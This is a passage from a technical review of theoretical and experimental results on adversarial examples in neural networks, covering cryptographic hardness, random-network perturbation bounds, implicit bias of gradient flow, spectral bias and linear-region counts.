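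The architecture contains a robust network and a moderately sized sample is enough to identify it, so the failure to find it comes from the algorithm, at least for algorithms that use only averages. The robust classifier must flip its label many times, whereas the easy one is fragile and doesn't oscillate. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge that the main open question is whether anything similar holds for natural data. Recent work applies the same framework to other problems. For example, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026), which doesn't study perturbed test inputs, finds a gap between what is possible with the data and what efficient statistical query algorithms can achieve.

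### Tasks built from cryptography

Bubeck and colleagues believed that the slab problem is hard for every efficient algorithm, but could not prove it. With Yin Tat Lee, they built a different task in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018). A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. In the new task, class 0 consists of random strings of d bits, and class 1 consists of the generator's outputs from seeds of d/2 bits.

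The outputs are so rare that a random string is almost certainly far from all of them. For d = 3072, the chance that it differs from some output in at most a tenth of its bits is below 2^(−95). A classifier that checks the distance to the nearest output is therefore extremely robust. But no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, with or without perturbations. Running a network of moderate size is itself an efficient computation, so here the function class is at fault. (Strictly, the generator also has to resist attacks designed for one particular string length.)

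Using the Blum–Blum–Shub generator moves the difficulty from the function class to learning. The generator depends on the product N of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can efficiently recognise its outputs, so an efficient classifier exists. A learner sees only examples. On the order of d of them contain enough information to determine the right classifier, but doing better than chance would require an efficient way to decide which numbers are squares modulo N without knowing the primes. Cryptographers believe that no such method exists.

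The published version, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), reports a gap that Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan found in the construction. Each string in class 1 includes its own seed, so an attacker can defeat the efficient test by corrupting the seed. Adding an error-correcting code fixes this, and the robust radius is then of order √d, comparable to the size of the inputs.

This result covers every efficient algorithm, but unlike the bound for statistical queries, it depends on an unproved assumption. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) shows that some limits on ordinary learning follow from NP-hardness instead of a cryptographic assumption, if one also counts the samples.

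### A periodic function in a hidden direction

The cryptographic strings look nothing like a network's oscillating output. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, prove a similar kind of hardness for a target that does oscillate. The inputs are standard normal in d dimensions, and the learner observes

y = cos(2πγ · w·x) + noise,

where w is a hidden unit vector, γ is the number of cycles per unit of distance, and the noise is at most β. The learner succeeds if its mean squared error beats the best constant prediction by at least 1 over some power of d.

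The theorem requires γ to be at least 2√d and at most polynomial in d, and β to be at least 1 over some power of d. Under these conditions, any polynomial-time learner would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The security of lattice-based cryptography relies on this problem being hard.

The same proof works for any periodic function with bounded slope, including the triangle wave that the tent networks compute. For d = 3072, 2√d is about 111 teeth per unit of distance. Eleven tents give 1024 teeth, enough to cover w·x from −4.6 to 4.6. That range includes all but about four inputs in a million, so a network with 22 hidden units can represent the target on almost all inputs. However, the theorem gives no running time for any particular d.

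The data also contain enough information, as long as β is below a small constant. An exhaustive search can test a fine grid of directions covering the sphere and keep the one that agrees with the most samples. It needs only on the order of d·ln(γ/β) samples, but takes exponential time.

The hardness disappears when the noise is small enough. Without noise, y determines γ·w·x up to a sign and an unknown whole number. Any d + 1 inputs satisfy a linear relation λ₁x₁ + … + λ_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0, so the same combination of the values γ·w·xᵢ is also zero. The unknown signs and whole numbers are therefore the coefficients of an integer relation among known numbers. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, a standard lattice method, finds this relation in polynomial time. Solving linear equations then gives w up to its sign, since w and −w produce the same cosine.

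This method tolerates noise of only about exp(−d³), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 3072, the observed values would have to be accurate to roughly ten billion decimal digits. Its running time also grows roughly as d⁶.

The LLL method is also relevant to the slab problem because it avoids earlier lower bounds for statistical query and gradient methods, which apply to the cosine target even without noise. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues argued that their own problem was probably hard for all algorithms. The only known exceptions to such statistical query bounds involved linear equations over finite fields, and they wrote that an exception for a real-valued problem would be "a remarkable breakthrough". Song and colleagues later found one for a different real-valued problem. Their method does not directly apply to the slabs, because the blur is far larger than LLL tolerates. They also note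 that statistical query lower bounds do not formally rule out stochastic gradient descent, because it can respond to individual examples.

The periodic target is less informative about robustness. If the label is the sign of the cosine, then at γ = 2√d with d = 3072 every input lies within a Euclidean distance of about 0.0023 of a true label flip. No classifier can be robust to larger perturbations there, so the learner's failure is a failure to find an accurate network. The function class does contain one, since 22 units are enough. The obstacle under ordinary noise is the algorithm, and that obstacle disappears when the observations are almost perfectly precise.

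### Robust and fragile networks with the same loss

A learner with unlimited computing time can still end up with a fragile network if a robust one has no lower loss. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis and colleagues construct two networks with the same architecture and zero loss, one fragile and one robust.

Half of the data have label 1 and are drawn uniformly from the corners of a cube, where every coordinate is 1/√d or −1/√d. The other half have label 0 and lie on the sphere of radius 1 through those corners, but outside a concentric cube that is 1 + ε times as wide, so ε sets the gap between the classes. For d = 3072 and ε = 1, the label-1 inputs have coordinates of ±0.018, and every label-0 input has at least one coordinate larger than 0.036 in absolute value.

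The fragile network f outputs 1 exactly when every coordinate is between −1/√d and 1/√d. Its 2d ReLU units measure how far each coordinate falls outside this range, and the network outputs 1 if the total is zero. It labels all the data correctly, but each label-1 input sits at a corner of the decision boundary. Any perturbation, however small, that moves even one coordinate outwards changes the label. A random perturbation therefore changes the label with probability 1 − 2^(−d).

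By Theorem 1, at least a fraction 1/2 − q of the M training and validation samples are unstable, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2q²M). For 60,000 samples and q = 0.01, the probability that fewer than 49% are unstable is at most about 6 in a million.

The robust network moves the limits out to (1 + ε/2)/√d, halfway across the gap. In the example, they are at ±0.027. The network correctly labels every data point and all inputs in a ball of radius just under ε/(2√d) around it. It has the same weight matrices as f and differs only in its constant terms.

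Bastounis and colleagues stress that the weights of the two networks can be arbitrarily close. This is partly because the weights can be rescaled. Multiplying the first layer of both networks by a tiny number κ shrinks the difference between their constant terms to κε/(2√d) without changing any labels. The limits of the robust network are still 1 + ε/2 times as far out as those of f.

Small weights do not help, for the same reason. Scaling down the score can make the Lipschitz constant of f arbitrarily small without moving its decision boundary. The score equals the threshold at the label-1 inputs, so no Lipschitz constant, however small, guarantees a margin there.

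The architecture contains the robust network, and finding it takes no unusual amount of computation, so the theorem implies that the problem is the loss given to the algorithm. The paper calls the instability inevitable, but the theorem proves only that a fragile network with zero loss exists, not that a training method would produce it.

### What if the data are only near the boundary?

The loss in the theorem compares the network's final output, 0 or 1, with the label, so it is zero for every network that classifies all the data correctly. Gradient descent doesn't work on this loss because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

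Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on the score before the threshold. At every label-1 input, f has a score of exactly zero, or 50% confidence. Slightly raising the constant term of the output layer lowers the loss on these inputs and raises it by less on the label-0 inputs, because their scores are already negative. So f is not a minimum of the cross-entropy over the whole distribution, and the change that lowers the loss also moves the boundary away from the corners.

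Fragility to arbitrarily small perturbations also requires the data to lie exactly on the boundary. A network of this form has zero loss if its limits are between 1/√d and (1 + ε)/√d. A perturbation one tenth as large as the robust network's radius can change the label of a corner only if the limits are in the first 5% of that range. Some networks are therefore still fragile to perturbations of a fixed size, and the thresholded loss does not penalise them.

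Random perturbations lose their effect much sooner. Suppose d = 3072 and the boundary lies outside the corners by a tenth of the perturbation's Euclidean length. An attacker can still cross it by moving a single coordinate, but a random perturbation spreads its length over all the coordinates and has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing it. The image classifiers that Sutton and colleagues tested behaved more like this, since random perturbations hardly ever changed their outputs.

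Bastounis and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could fix the instability, but warn that checking every point around every input can be overwhelming in high dimensions. In their example, though, one random perturbation of a label-1 input is almost certain to reveal f's instability. Proving that a network is robust throughout a ball is harder in general.

A network that is robust on the sample may still be unstable on future inputs. Moving k of the 2^d corners onto the robust network's boundary makes a new input unstable with probability k/2^(d+1). For d = 20 and k = 1,000, that is about 0.05%, so a sample of 1,000 inputs has a 62% chance of containing no unstable ones. Finding rarer failures requires a correspondingly larger sample, whatever the training method.

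### Inputs known only approximately

In the earlier paper on the ceiling function, Bastounis and colleagues also consider an algorithm that can read each coordinate of the training inputs to any finite precision, but not exactly, and that must eventually stop. It must output a network's values on the training inputs, and that network's cost must be within a chosen tolerance of the minimum.

Their Theorem 3.4 applies to any ReLU architecture with at least one hidden layer. It requires at least 3(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)⋯(N_(L−1) + 1) training inputs, which is 30,603 for two hidden layers of 100 units. It also requires a cost function for which any cost within the tolerance means that every output is within a fixed distance, less than 1/2, of its label. Under these conditions, for every randomised algorithm and every p below 1/2, some training sets have a network with minimal cost, but the algorithm's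 answer is wrong by a fixed amount with probability greater than p. So no algorithm can guarantee success with a probability above 1/2.

The proof uses the same points as the ceiling-function theorem, but the size of the cue, δ, may now be zero. As before, a network of the given architecture can fit every label when δ is above zero, but has too few affine pieces to fit them all when δ = 0. An algorithm that stops after reading finitely many digits cannot distinguish zero from a sufficiently small δ, and the two cases require different answers.

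In the theorem, the algorithm fails because it is given too little information, not because it runs out of time or gets stuck in a local minimum. If it knew that δ was either zero or at least 10^(−6), it could read enough digits to tell which.

Theorem 3.4 does not require the network to be robust, either. The network that no algorithm can reliably compute depends on the cue, as in the ceiling-function theorem, so it has an adversarial example at distance δ. Bastounis and colleagues leave open whether the larger, stable networks from their first theorem are approximate solutions of some robust optimisation problem, and whether an efficient algorithm could solve that problem.

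## Proofs about random networks and networks trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from random weights and, if it runs long enough, approaches networks with a particular structure. For simple networks, mathematicians can describe both the start and the end well enough to have proved that small perturbations can flip the label at each stage, even when a robust network exists. In most of these proofs, the flip doesn't require oscillation.

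The label here is the sign of the score, 1 or −1. Inputs have Euclidean length √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. Distances are Euclidean unless stated to be l-infinity.

### One gradient step

Let f be the score of a random network and g its gradient at the input x, which points in the direction where the score rises fastest. Moving a distance r against the gradient lowers a positive score by about r‖g‖, as long as the gradient stays nearly the same along the way. The score therefore reaches zero, and the label flips, at a distance of about |f(x)|/‖g‖. This distance is much smaller than ‖x‖ if |f(x)| is much smaller than ‖g‖·‖x‖.

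Consider a network with one hidden layer of k ReLU units,

f(x) = (a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a_k·ReLU(w_k·x))/√k,

where each aᵢ is randomly 1 or −1 and the entries of each wᵢ are Gaussian with variance 1/d. The terms have random signs and largely cancel, so in a wide network f(x) is close to a normal variable with variance 1/2. About half of the units are active, which makes ‖g‖² about 1/2 as well. The ratio |f(x)|/‖g‖ is therefore below 1.96 in about 95% of random networks. For d = 3072, the input has a length of 55.4.

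The l-infinity distance is small too. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, showed that the coordinates of g behave almost like independent Gaussian values, so no small group of pixels dominates. Moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its gradient changes the score by about 0.8·ε√d·‖g‖. For d = 3072, an ε of 0.044, about 4% of a typical coordinate, is enough to flip the label in the same 95% of networks.

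Over this distance the network's score changes almost linearly and crosses zero once. The label flips close to x because the network behaves like a linear classifier there, as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed for deep networks in general.

However, a random network's labels are unrelated to the true ones, and on two balanced classes it is right about half the time. These results describe how easily an untrained network's label changes.

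### Width and depth

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, with probability approaching 1 as the input dimension d grows, a perturbation of size ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the label. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, finds such a perturbation. The gradient doesn't vanish because each layer has far more inputs than outputs, so even after the ReLU sets a large share of the inputs to zero, the rest can still move the output in every direction.

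Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, so the vulnerability comes from the network rather than from the data, as it does in Shafahi and colleagues' bounds. They also trained networks of two to eight layers, with 100 units per hidden layer, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to length 28, which makes ‖x‖/√d equal to 1, and for most of 1,000 images they found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. This distance matches the scale in the theorem, but that does not prove that the trained networks' fragility comes from their random initialization.

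The narrowing is unnecessary for networks with one hidden layer. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step of constant length flips the label of a random ReLU network whose width is between a power of ln d and roughly exp(d^0.24). With smooth activation functions, the result holds for any width that grows subexponentially in d.

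These conditions apply to very large d. Two of the conditions for ReLU networks are that k is at least of order (ln d)⁶ and that (ln k)⁴ is at most of order d/ln d. With the unspecified constants set to 1 and d = 3072, no k satisfies both, because it would have to be above 268,000 and below 84. The paper's experiments are better evidence at realistic sizes. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a gradient step flipped the label in all 10,000 combinations of network and input. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers once d and k were larger.

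*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the theorem to networks of any fixed depth whose narrowest layer is wider than some power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. The power in the proof is 240 times the number of hidden layers, so a network with two hidden layers would need a width of more than 10⁵⁰⁰. The perturbation is still of order ‖x‖/√d, with a constant that grows exponentially with depth.

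Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. The earlier proofs show that the network is nearly linear throughout a ball around x, but theirs follows the score only along the gradient. The scale of the input still matters, because if every unit computes ReLU(t − 1) and the input is much shorter than √d, no unit is active and a small perturbation doesn't change the score.

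Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with at least d³ hidden layers and a suitable width has no label flips, with probability at least 0.9. The scores of any two inputs of equal length then differ by at most a fraction of order √(ln d/d), so the network gives every input the same label. This happens because each random ReLU layer brings inputs closer together in direction. Two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 0, and after one, two, three and four wide layers the cosine is about 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68. In Telgarsky's tent networks, by contrast, depth multiplies oscillations.

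### Random convolutional networks

Image classifiers are often convolutional. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves, without using gradients, that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples. The input has d numbers, called channels, at each position, and the proof applies the same rotation to the channels at every position. A random convolutional first layer is equally likely to have any orientation, so the rotation does not change the distribution of the network.

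If the activation functions are odd, meaning σ(−t) = −σ(t), the network gives opposite scores to x and −x. Among rotated copies of x with nonzero scores, half therefore get each label. By an isoperimetric inequality for rotations, almost every copy is close to copies with the other label, and x very likely is too.

Only the first layer has to be random. The later layers can have any depth, width and weights, as long as they have odd activations and do not depend on the first layer. For even d, with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32), the label flips (or the score is exactly zero) within a distance of

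τ‖x‖/√(d − 2).

A fully connected layer is the special case with a single position. For d = 3072 and a probability of 95%, τ is 10.9 and the distance is about a fifth of the input's length. With four channels, the bound is several times the input's length, so it isn't useful for a first layer that reads the three colours of a photograph. The proof does not construct the perturbation, so it gives no l-infinity bound smaller than the Euclidean one. It also doesn't show that the network is nearly linear, since the later layers may oscillate.

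Daniely proved a similar result for ReLU networks of fixed depth if the numbers of channels grow fast enough. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) reduced the distance to order ‖x‖/√N, where N is the total number of coordinates, and showed that one gradient step flips the label with probability at least 0.95. The coordinates of the gradient also shrink as the number of positions grows, so the perturbation is small in l-infinity distance. This proof requires fixed depth, smooth activations, enough channels in every layer and a limit on how much the number of channels grows between layers. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

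### Where gradient flow leads

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour they have at random initialization. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, avoided this question by studying the weights that training approaches as the loss goes to zero.

Their network has one hidden layer of any width,

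N(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_k·ReLU(w_k·x + b_k),

and m training points xᵢ of length √d with labels yᵢ. Gradient flow minimises the logistic or the exponential loss. Once the total loss is low enough that every training point has the right label, the weights keep growing without limit and the loss tends to zero. Multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies the score by 100 and changes no label. The labels therefore depend only on the direction of the weight vector, that is, on the ratios between the weights.

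Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, had proved that this direction converges to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the sum of squared weights while keeping yᵢN(xᵢ) at 1 or more for every training point. A stationary point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Every minimum of this problem must satisfy them, but other points can too. Many networks fit the data, and the tendency of training to reach some of them rather than others is an example of implicit bias.

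Researchers call the problem margin maximisation, where the margin is the size of the score relative to the weights. For a linear classifier, increasing this margin also increases the distance from the inputs to the decision boundary. Vardi and colleagues proved that the two goals can conflict in a network with a hidden layer.

Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that the training points are nearly perpendicular. If M is the largest absolute inner product between two different points, the condition is

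m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(M + 1)).

Let q be the share of the smaller class. For every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, there is then a perturbation z, a positive multiple of

S = y₁x₁ + … + y_mx_m,

with a length of at most order √(d/(q²m)). Subtracting z from any training point with label 1 brings the score down to −1 or less, and adding it to any point with label −1 brings the score up to 1 or more. If m is proportional to d and M stays bounded, the length of z is bounded too, while the inputs have length √d.

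If the coordinates of S are of similar size, this Euclidean length corresponds to an l-infinity change of order 1/(q√m). This holds for points with random coordinates, but not for every set of nearly perpendicular points.

The architecture also contains a robust network if it has at least m hidden units. For exactly perpendicular points, Vardi and colleagues use one unit per training point, with the output

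yᵢ·ReLU(2xᵢ·x/d − 1).

At xᵢ, the unit for that point contributes yᵢ, and all the other units are off. The general construction allows inner products between points of up to a constant fraction of d, and flipping a point's label still takes a perturbation proportional to √d.

### Why the robust network is not a stationary point

The KKT conditions show what goes wrong. They require numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 for which every hidden unit j satisfies

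w_j = v_j·(λ₁y₁a_j1x₁ + … + λ_my_ma_jmx_m),

b_j = v_j·(λ₁y₁a_j1 + … + λ_my_ma_jm).

Here a_ji is 1 if the unit is active at xᵢ and 0 if it is off. At the exact switching point, a_ji can be any value between 0 and 1.

If the training points are exactly perpendicular, multiplying the first equation by S gives

w_j·S = v_j·d·(λ₁a_j1 + … + λ_ma_jm).

This is either zero or has the same sign as v_j. Subtracting a multiple of S therefore never strengthens a unit that raises the score and never weakens a unit that lowers it. The small effects of many units add up in one direction, so flipping the label requires no oscillation.

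The same S works for every training point and every network that gradient flow can approach on this data, whatever the network's width or starting weights. This agrees with the experiments in which one perturbation fools a network on many inputs, and with those in which adversarial examples made for one network also fool others.

The robust network violates the second equation. Each of its units is active at only one training point, so the equation would make b_j equal to λᵢ|v_j|, which cannot be negative. But each unit needs a constant term of −1 to stay off at and near the other training points. Gradient flow therefore cannot converge in direction to this network, even though the network fits all the data.

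### A hundred clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) shows that gradient flow on clustered data finds networks that generalise well but are not robust.

Suppose images with d = 3072 pixel values form 100 clusters, half with label 1 and half with label −1. At each cluster's centre, every pixel value is 0.25 or 0.75. If we write these values as −1 and 1, each centre becomes a vector of length √d. We choose these vectors to be perpendicular, with no other pattern in their signs.

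One network averages the cluster directions. It has two hidden units and the score

ReLU(P·x/d) − ReLU(Q·x/d),

where P is the sum of the centres with label 1 and Q the sum of the others. At a centre with label 1, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Subtracting (P − Q)/100 from the input changes both outputs to 1/2, which puts the input on the decision boundary. This perturbation has length √d/10, or 5.54, and no shorter one reaches the boundary. Twice the perturbation brings the score to −1, and its length of 11.1 is exactly √(d/(q²m)) for m = 100 and q = 1/2.

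The coordinates of P − Q have an average absolute value of about 8, so changing every coordinate by 0.125 in the right direction is enough. This l-infinity distance of 0.125 is 0.031 on the original pixel scale, or about 8/255.

The other network gives each centre's direction its own unit, as in the robust construction. A perturbation shorter than √d/2 = 27.7 cannot switch off the correct unit or switch on any other. The same is true of any l-infinity perturbation below 0.5, which is about 32/255 on the pixel scale.

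| | Two averaged directions | 100 separate directions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 2 | 100 |
| Euclidean margin at a centre | 5.5 | at least 27.7 |
| l-infinity margin in pixel values | about 8/255 | at least 32/255 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights with scores of ±1 at the centres | 0.51 | 200 |

The averaging network can still have excellent test accuracy. Randomly moving every pixel up or down by 0.125 almost never changes the label it assigns, even though the total length of this change is 27.7, five times that of the adversarial perturbation.

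The last row of the table shows why a preference for small weights favours averaging. One averaged unit serves 50 clusters, while each separate unit needs its own weights and a large negative constant term. The averaging network satisfies the KKT conditions if we leave out constant terms, and a nearly identical network satisfies them if we include constant terms.

Li and others later called this tendency feature averaging. In the example, though, separating the directions is not enough to make the network robust. If we remove the constant terms from the network with 100 units and rescale its scores at the centres to ±1, the margin drops to √(3072/51), or about 7.8. An attacker can then add a small multiple of each of the 50 centres of the opposite class, and the 50 weak responses add up.

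### Few samples in many dimensions

Theorem 4.1 covers far fewer samples than ordinary training uses; CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images. For exactly perpendicular inputs with d = 3072, the theorem allows up to 1,024 training points. For random directions, the largest inner product quickly reaches a hundred or more, so the condition allows only about eight points. If two training images have an inner product of a tenth of d, it allows only three.

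Vardi and colleagues extend the theorem to datasets of any size if only a few points end up with the smallest score, yᵢN(xᵢ) = 1 in the rescaled network. A large, well-separated dataset might meet this condition, but one has to train the network to find out. In their experiments, the perturbation from the theorem also changed almost all labels on datasets much larger than the input dimension, and widening the network did not change how large the perturbation had to be.

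The proof also covers only networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow rather than finite steps, with a loss that goes to zero. It does not cover early stopping or adversarial training, which minimises a different loss. The theorem therefore shows that standard training can fail to find a robust network even when its function class contains one, but not that this happens in deep image classifiers.

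### An activation function that helps

Changing the activation function can reverse the result on clustered data. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), Min and Vidal (2025) proved this for shallow networks with a polynomial ReLU, which raises the output of an ordinary ReLU to a power. When the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, gradient flow finds networks that are robust to perturbations of constant size. These centres are √2 apart, so the perturbations are a fixed fraction of the distance between them.

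Raising the units' outputs to a power can increase the margin. In the example with 100 clusters, we can square the outputs of the separate units without constant terms. At the perturbation that used to reach the boundary, the right unit outputs 50/51 and each of the 50 opposing units outputs 1/51, so the two sides tie before squaring. After squaring, the right unit contributes 0.96 and the opposing units only 0.02 in total. The Euclidean margin rises from 7.8 to 39.2, which is half the distance between two centres and the most any classifier can guarantee for both.

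Squaring doesn't help the averaging network, because its two outputs are equal after squaring exactly when they were equal before. Squaring helps only if training keeps the directions apart, so Min and Vidal's result about where gradient flow leads is essential.

### Slow convergence to a robust network

Even when the limit of training is robust, gradient descent may take a long time to get there. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this for a network with a single input coordinate and the score

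ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

The two training points are −1, with label −1, and 1, with label 1. The best decision boundary is x = 0, with a margin of 1 at both points. The Euclidean and l-infinity distances are equal because there is only one coordinate.

Both gradient flow and gradient descent converge to the best boundary once the exponential loss is below 0.5. But for almost all starting weights from which this holds, gradient descent with a fixed step size of at most 0.5 approaches the optimal margin only at a rate of 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. After each unit has specialised in one training point, the boundary is at

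(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero, while the denominator grows only as ln(t). Halving the remaining distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

Smorodinsky and colleagues ran gradient descent from 10,000 random starts with constant terms of zero. The training loss fell below 0.5 within 10,000 steps in 2,368 of these runs. For about 10% of those 2,368, the theory predicts a numerator of at least 1 in the limit, so getting within 0.01 of the optimal margin would need a denominator of about 100, which would take on the order of e¹⁰⁰ steps.

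However, slow progress towards the best margin doesn't make the network fragile. Suppose w₁ starts at 2.85 and w₂ at −0.25, with constant terms of zero and a step size of 0.3. The update equations then give an initial margin of 1, which falls to about 0.79 in the first few hundred steps and slowly recovers to about 0.91 after a million steps and 0.94 after a billion. Smorodinsky and colleagues think it highly improbable that larger networks converge faster, but their proof covers only this network. In this example, the slow rate reduces the margin by at most about a fifth, whereas on perpendicular data in many dimensions the implicit bias can make the margin a vanishing fraction of what a robust network achieves.

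## Experiments with targets of known frequency

The tent networks prove that a small ReLU network can oscillate very fast, but Telgarsky chose their weights by hand. To find out whether training produces similar oscillations, researchers have trained networks on functions whose frequency they set. They have also counted how often a network's slope or label changes along a line.

### Sums of sine waves

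In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network, 256 units wide, to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves on [0,1]. The waves completed 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles over the interval, and the training set was 200 evenly spaced points. During training, the researchers split the network's output into its frequencies and compared the amplitude of each with its amplitude in the target.

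The network fitted the waves in order of frequency, slowest first. The order stayed the same when amplitude increased with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, although the fast waves then accounted for most of the error. This tendency is called spectral bias, and Xu and colleagues described it as the frequency principle.

Such a network can easily represent fifty cycles, since seven tents, with 14 hidden units in total, complete 64 cycles over the same interval. The delay therefore comes from training, not from the function class.

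Networks take longer to learn fast waves partly because fast waves are steep. A sine wave of amplitude 1 has a maximum slope of about 31 if it completes 5 cycles, and about 314 if it completes 50. A network's slope cannot exceed the product of its layers' spectral norms (the most each layer's matrix can stretch a vector). Gradient descent increases these norms only gradually, and Rahaman and colleagues saw them rise as the network fitted the faster waves. They also derived an upper limit on how quickly gradient descent can correct an error at a given frequency. With one input coordinate, the limit is inversely proportional to the frequency, so it is a tenth as high for 50 cycles as for 5.

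*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) later proved a version of spectral bias for very wide networks, whose training behaves almost like that of a linear model. The error in these networks splits into components that shrink at different rates. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the slowly varying components are easier to learn. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extended the theory to new inputs and to deep, convolutional and residual networks, but still assumed that training behaves almost linearly.

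Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found spectral bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also found that, on CIFAR-10, changes to training that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the images of each class. A perturbation of 8/255 stays close to the original image, so the frequency near the images matters more for adversarial examples than the overall frequency.

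Rahaman and colleagues also found that a network learns high frequencies more easily when the data lie on a complicated curved surface. If the data follow a curve that winds back and forth through the input space, a label can alternate quickly along the curve and still vary slowly across the space around it.

### Noise in the weights

In a second experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained the network on waves of 10 to 50 cycles until it fitted them all. They then moved the weights a fixed distance in a random direction, measured the amplitude at each frequency again, and averaged over 100 directions. The fast waves lost much more of their amplitude than the slow ones. The researchers concluded that the weights have to be finely tuned to one another to produce high frequencies, and that such weights fill only a small part of the space of all weights.

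In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) similarly perturbed a sawtooth network built by hand, a version of Telgarsky's construction that makes 2ⁿ teeth with 3n + 4 units. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight and constant term, and most of the teeth disappeared. They plot one function before and after adding noise, but don't report how many teeth remain at different noise levels.

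The damage depends on the kind of error. If the weights 2 and −4 become 1.8 and −3.6, all the tents in the twenty-unit network are 10% too low, and the label flips 506 times instead of 1024, counting each point where the score crosses 1/2. Each additional tent multiplies the number of flips by about 1.8 instead of 2, so growth is still exponential. Random errors also shift the breakpoints and the constant terms, so different parts of the sawtooth no longer line up.

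Fragile weights make it less likely that training will produce a sawtooth by accident and retain it, but they don't affect how sensitive the network's label is to changes in the input, which is what matters for adversarial examples.

### Affine pieces before and after training

Hanin and Rolnick also counted affine pieces in ordinary networks. They proved that when the weights and constant terms are random, the average number of pieces on a line segment is roughly proportional to the number of hidden units times the segment's length, so depth does not multiply the count.

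This is because a unit creates a breakpoint only where its input crosses the level at which it switches on. With the usual random weights, a unit's input has a moderate slope, so it cannot swing many times across a wide range of values over a limited stretch of the line. On average, it therefore crosses a randomly placed switching level only a few times. In the tent network, by contrast, the input to each layer crosses the second unit's switching level on every swing.

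The theorem also applies during training, as long as the weights and constant terms still have a smooth random distribution. But the bound then depends on how steep the units have become and how tightly their constant terms cluster, which can only be measured by experiment.

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST for 20 passes through the training set and reached a test accuracy of 95% to 98%. In each of six runs, they drew 100 lines, each through the origin and a random training image, and computed exactly where every linear piece began and ended. Before training, the number of pieces was almost equal to the number of hidden units. It fell slightly early in training and then recovered, but never moved far from its starting value.

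For three hidden layers of 64 units, this means roughly 200 pieces. Hanin and Rolnick compare their counts with the universal limit of 2 to the power of the number of units, about 6 × 10⁵⁷ here. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because a network with these widths can have at most 65³ = 274,625 pieces on a line. Even so, 200 is less than a thousandth of that maximum.

Hanin and Rolnick also measured the distance from an input to the nearest breakpoint in any direction. The average over 10,000 random inputs per network stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of hidden units. With 192 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. They call this distance a heuristic lower bound on the typical distance to an adversarial example, because two inputs on the same piece are unlikely to get different labels. The bound is weak, since changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by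 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.88, over a hundred times further. A perturbation can therefore cross many breakpoints without flipping the label.

Later work has mostly confirmed and refined these counts. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), Hanin and Rolnick's second paper showed that the average number of pieces in higher-dimensional slices also grows at a similar rate in deep and shallow networks. In some of their experiments, the shallow networks had slightly more pieces. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures the density of pieces near the data instead of over the whole input space.

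### Can gradient descent learn a sawtooth?

These networks were trained on digits, which don't require rapid oscillation. A harder test is to give a deep network a target that only deep networks can represent compactly and see whether the network learns it by gradient descent.

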